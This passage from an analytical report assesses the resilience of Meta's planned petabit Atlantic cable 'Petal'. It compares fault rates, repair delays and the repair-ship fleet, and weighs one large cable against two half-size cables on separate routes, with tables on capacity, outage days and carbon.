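The conflict also blocks new cables that would provide alternatives. Meta's 2Africa cable still had a large gap in the Red Sea five years after the company announced its plans, according to Insurance Journal's *Google, Meta Delay Red Sea Cables as Security Risks Rattle Plans* (2025). SeaMeWe-6's owners tried to avoid the Red Sea by routing their cable through the Persian Gulf and across Saudi Arabia, but Mauldin reports that hostilities in the Gulf appear to have delayed that route too.

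### How often cables break

Subsea cables have about 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide, according to ICPC's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Accidents involving people, mainly from fishing and anchors, cause 70 to 80% of them. Dragged anchors cause about 30% of all faults, or around 60 a year. Deliberate damage causes less than 1%.

The number of cable faults has stayed stable while the network has grown from 1 million km in 2014 to about 1.7 million km in 2025, so the rate per kilometer has fallen by about 40%. At the current average, a 7,000 km cable would have 0.6 to 0.8 faults a year, or about one every 15 to 19 months. Petal's rate should be lower, because most damage happens in water less than 300 m deep and most of an Atlantic crossing is far deeper.

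The repair itself is fairly quick. ITU's *Report of the Working Groups* (2026), produced with the ICPC, gives typical times for each stage.

| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Locate the fault from shore | 1–3 days |
| Prepare the ship, spare parts and permits | 3–5 days |
| Sail to the fault | 2–5 days |
| Find and lift the cable | hours to several days |
| Join in the new section | 1–3 days |
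| Put the cable back and bury it | 1–2 days |
| Test it | less than 1 day |

The first three stages take a total of 6 to 13 days, yet the average wait before a repair began was more than 50 days in 2024, up from less than 20 in 2012. ITU reports that the numbers of repairs and repair ships stayed stable, so neither explains the increase. Even a six-month wait for each of the three Red Sea cables cut in 2024 would have added only about 3 days to that year's average. Digital Watch's *Setting the Scene*, a summary of a conference session, attributes the delays to permits and other regulation, and reports a longest delay of 947 days.

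*Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) reports that about 22 ships worldwide can repair subsea cables. Each handles seven to nine faults in an average year, which is manageable if the faults are spread out. But ships are not always near the fault. Africa has one permanent, dedicated repair ship, based in Cape Town, more than ten days' sailing from the north of the continent.

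The maintenance fleet is also aging. *You've Read About Submarine Cable Breaks. Now Read About the Repairs* (Mauldin, 2025) reports that about two thirds of maintenance ships will reach the end of their service life by 2040, while total cable length grows by 48%. Fifteen replacements and five additional ships would cost about $3 billion. At $150 million, each ship would cost less than half the likely price of a 7,000 km cable.

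Petal's multi-core fiber may lengthen the work aboard a repair ship. The ITU notes that multi-core fiber has made joining cables slower, but that high fiber counts have had a greater effect. A cable with 48 ordinary fiber pairs would therefore probably take longer to join than Petal.

### Why the Atlantic is different

The Atlantic differs from the Red Sea more in the spacing of its cables than in their number. Fifteen cables pass through the Bab el-Mandeb Strait at the Red Sea's southern end, and Nigel Bayliff of Google counted 21 across the Atlantic. But the strait is only about 30 km wide, while Meta's Atlantic cables land as far apart as Massachusetts and South Carolina, so a single anchor could hardly damage cables to both.

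Detours are also shorter. Anjana and Aurora are only 121 and 268 km longer than Petal's planned route, which adds less than 3 milliseconds to a round trip. If traffic also needed 1,500 km of extra land fiber to reach its destination in Europe, that would add another 15 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice the delay, provided the other cables had enough spare capacity.

Access for repairs is easier too. A coastal state has full sovereignty only out to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from its baseline. Farther out, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea generally bars it from impeding cable maintenance on its continental shelf. Off western France, much of the shallow seabed where damage is most likely lies beyond the 12-mile line. Repairs in accessible European waters can be fast. According to the ICPC, two cables damaged in the Baltic in November 2024 were working again within two weeks, and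 traffic continued without interruption.

A war could remove these advantages, because an attacker would only have to cut cables in several places faster than ships could repair them. The US Navy deactivated its cable ship *Zeus* in 2025, leaving the United States without a government-operated repair vessel. Nikolich and Gallo describe how Britain, Norway and the United States tracked and disrupted a covert Russian exercise off Norway in spring 2026 that simulated an attack on the two cables to Svalbard. The ICPC knows of no verified state sabotage of cables since the Second World War, so the probability of a wartime campaign against cables is hard to estimate from past faults.

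### One petabit cable or two half-size ones

In their engineering post, Rivera Hartling and colleagues write that Petal will bring "stronger resiliency" to Europe. One objection is that a single cut would remove a full petabit of capacity. To test both points, the table uses the design capacities of Meta's three newest Atlantic cables: Petal at 1,000 Tbps, Anjana at 480 and Aurora at 497.

| Cables | Total | Lost if the largest cable fails | Capacity left |
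|---|---|---|---|
| Anjana and Aurora | 977 Tbps | 497 Tbps (51%) | 480 Tbps |
| The same plus Petal | 1,977 Tbps | 1,000 Tbps (51%) | 977 Tbps |
| The same plus two 500 Tbps cables | 1,977 Tbps | 500 Tbps (25%) | 1,477 Tbps |

Both sides are right, because they compare Petal with different things. Building Petal would double the capacity that survives the worst single cut, while the share at risk would stay at 51%. But Petal would leave 500 Tbps less after such a cut than two half-size cables on separate routes. Meta's other Atlantic cables would reduce these shares. Petal would make up 38% of the total if Marea (224 Tbps) and Amitié (400 Tbps) were included, though Meta owns only part of both.

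The shares are a poor guide to the effect on service, however, since a cut affects users only if the remaining cables cannot carry the traffic. Suppose Petal carries 300 Tbps, while Anjana and Aurora together carry 400 Tbps and have terminals lit for 600. If Petal fails, the other two have only 200 Tbps of lit capacity free, so they cannot carry 100 Tbps of its traffic. Their design capacity is enough for all 700 Tbps, but part of it is unlit.

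Two half-size cables would avoid this shortage, because one cut would displace only 150 Tbps. With Petal, Meta could avoid it by lighting another 100 Tbps on the other cables in advance. That would take 125 wavelengths of 800 gigabits per second in each direction and cost far less than a second cable. Some traffic, such as copies between data centers, could also wait. However, Meta may sell some of Aurora's fiber to other companies, so it can count only on the fiber it keeps there.

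Separate routes matter even more than spare terminals. Customers lost the combined capacity of the four Red Sea cables when a single accident, in all likelihood, disabled them together. Two half-size cables laid side by side across a shallow shelf would be almost as vulnerable as one large cable and would need two repairs.

For this reason, Petal's French landing point will affect its value as a backup. Marea, Anjana, Amitié and Google's Dunant already land around the Bay of Biscay, all within about 400 km of one another. If Petal approached the coast close to one of them, the same anchor might damage both. Aurora, which lands in Denmark, gives Meta a route well away from them.

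The next table shows how repair time changes the comparison, assuming that every cable has one fault a year that stops all its traffic and that faults on separate routes are independent.

| Repair time | One 1 Pbps cable: days a year with no capacity | Two 0.5 Pbps cables: days with half | Two 0.5 Pbps cables: days with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 | 27 | 0.5 |
| 57 days | 57 | 96 | 9 |
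| 150 days, as in the Red Sea | 150 | 177 | 62 |

Both designs lose the same amount of capacity on average over the year. Splitting the cable replaces a few complete outages with more frequent partial ones, which spare capacity elsewhere can cover more easily. But the time with neither cable working grows with the square of the repair time. A second route almost eliminates complete outages if repairs take 14 days, but still leaves two months of them if repairs take 150 days.

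Two half-size cables on separate routes would be more resilient than Petal, even though Petal can run on power from one end. Meta could easily afford a second cable, but that cable would need its own permits and more time from a limited number of cable ships.

### What one cable saves

Meta argues that the larger cable saves materials, resources and carbon compared with two 0.5 Pbps systems. The company gives no amounts, but the single cable would clearly save some, because a second would require materials for another 7,000 km of cable, about 100 more repeaters and another laying voyage. A second cable would also have its own faults, which cost an average of £500,000 to £1 million each to repair, according to the ICPC.

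Little of the saving comes from electricity. Under the illustrative power budgets for the two designs, Petal would draw 14 kilowatts less than two cables like Anjana, or about 123,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what a dozen American homes use. The terminals add no saving, because the same traffic needs the same number of wavelengths either way.

The carbon argument is therefore mainly about manufacturing and ships. The paper *Exploring Alignment of Resilience and Sustainability in Subsea Telecoms Networks* also includes manufacturing, specialized vessels and decommissioning in a cable's footprint. But Sustainable Subsea Networks (2023), a research project, describes the footprint of subsea cables as relatively small, partly to explain why studies of internet emissions have focused on data centers. Meta's claim is sound, but the saving is too small to settle whether one cable or two would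 be better.

### Who controls the routes

Petal has a funder because it is privately owned. Companies that sell capacity have to find enough buyers before they build. Laurie Miller, president of Southern Cross Cable Network, whose Pacific cables date from 2000, said that there was demand for a replacement but that the business case was the "hardest justification". Blackman reports the remark from the conference where Meta and Google discussed their own cables. Meta can justify a cable by its own traffic, and it has invested in more than 20 subsea projects.

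If Meta keeps Petal's capacity for itself, other networks benefit only indirectly. Miller, of TeleGeography, does not expect the current building boom to cause prices to collapse, because content providers are building much of the new capacity for their own use. Petal could still free space on older cables as Meta moves its traffic off them. During a Petal outage, that traffic would move back, and Meta might compete with smaller companies for spare capacity.

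Content providers already account for most of the capacity in use across the Atlantic, so their choices of route, supplier and landing point shape the whole network. A company's own mistakes can also affect all its cables at once. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another and took its services offline for about six hours, although no cable was damaged. Two routes are less exposed to that kind of failure if they have different owners.

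Outsiders also know little about how prepared the owners are. Kentik noted that the operators of the Red Sea cables had said nothing publicly about the cuts, and that Microsoft drew bad press for being open while its competitors stayed silent. In the United States, Cooter reports, worried lawmakers have called on large service providers to give details of all their cables. ITU says that commercial agreements determine which cables repair ships fix first. Nikolich and Gallo want a US federal authority with emergency powers to make that decision.

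France has some control over Petal because the cable has to land there. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state can set conditions for cables that enter its territory or territorial sea, as the FCC does through its licence at the American end. France's power covers the landing and the last 22 km of the route, but not how much spare capacity Meta keeps on Anjana or Aurora.

The European Union's Action Plan on Cable Security, published in February 2025, covers prevention, detection, response and deterrence, and proposes a reserve fleet of cable ships for emergencies. The fleet could shorten repairs to any cable in European waters, including an American-owned one. It would do less to reduce Europe's reliance on a few American owners, because that would require other companies to pay for cables. The plan does not require European ownership.
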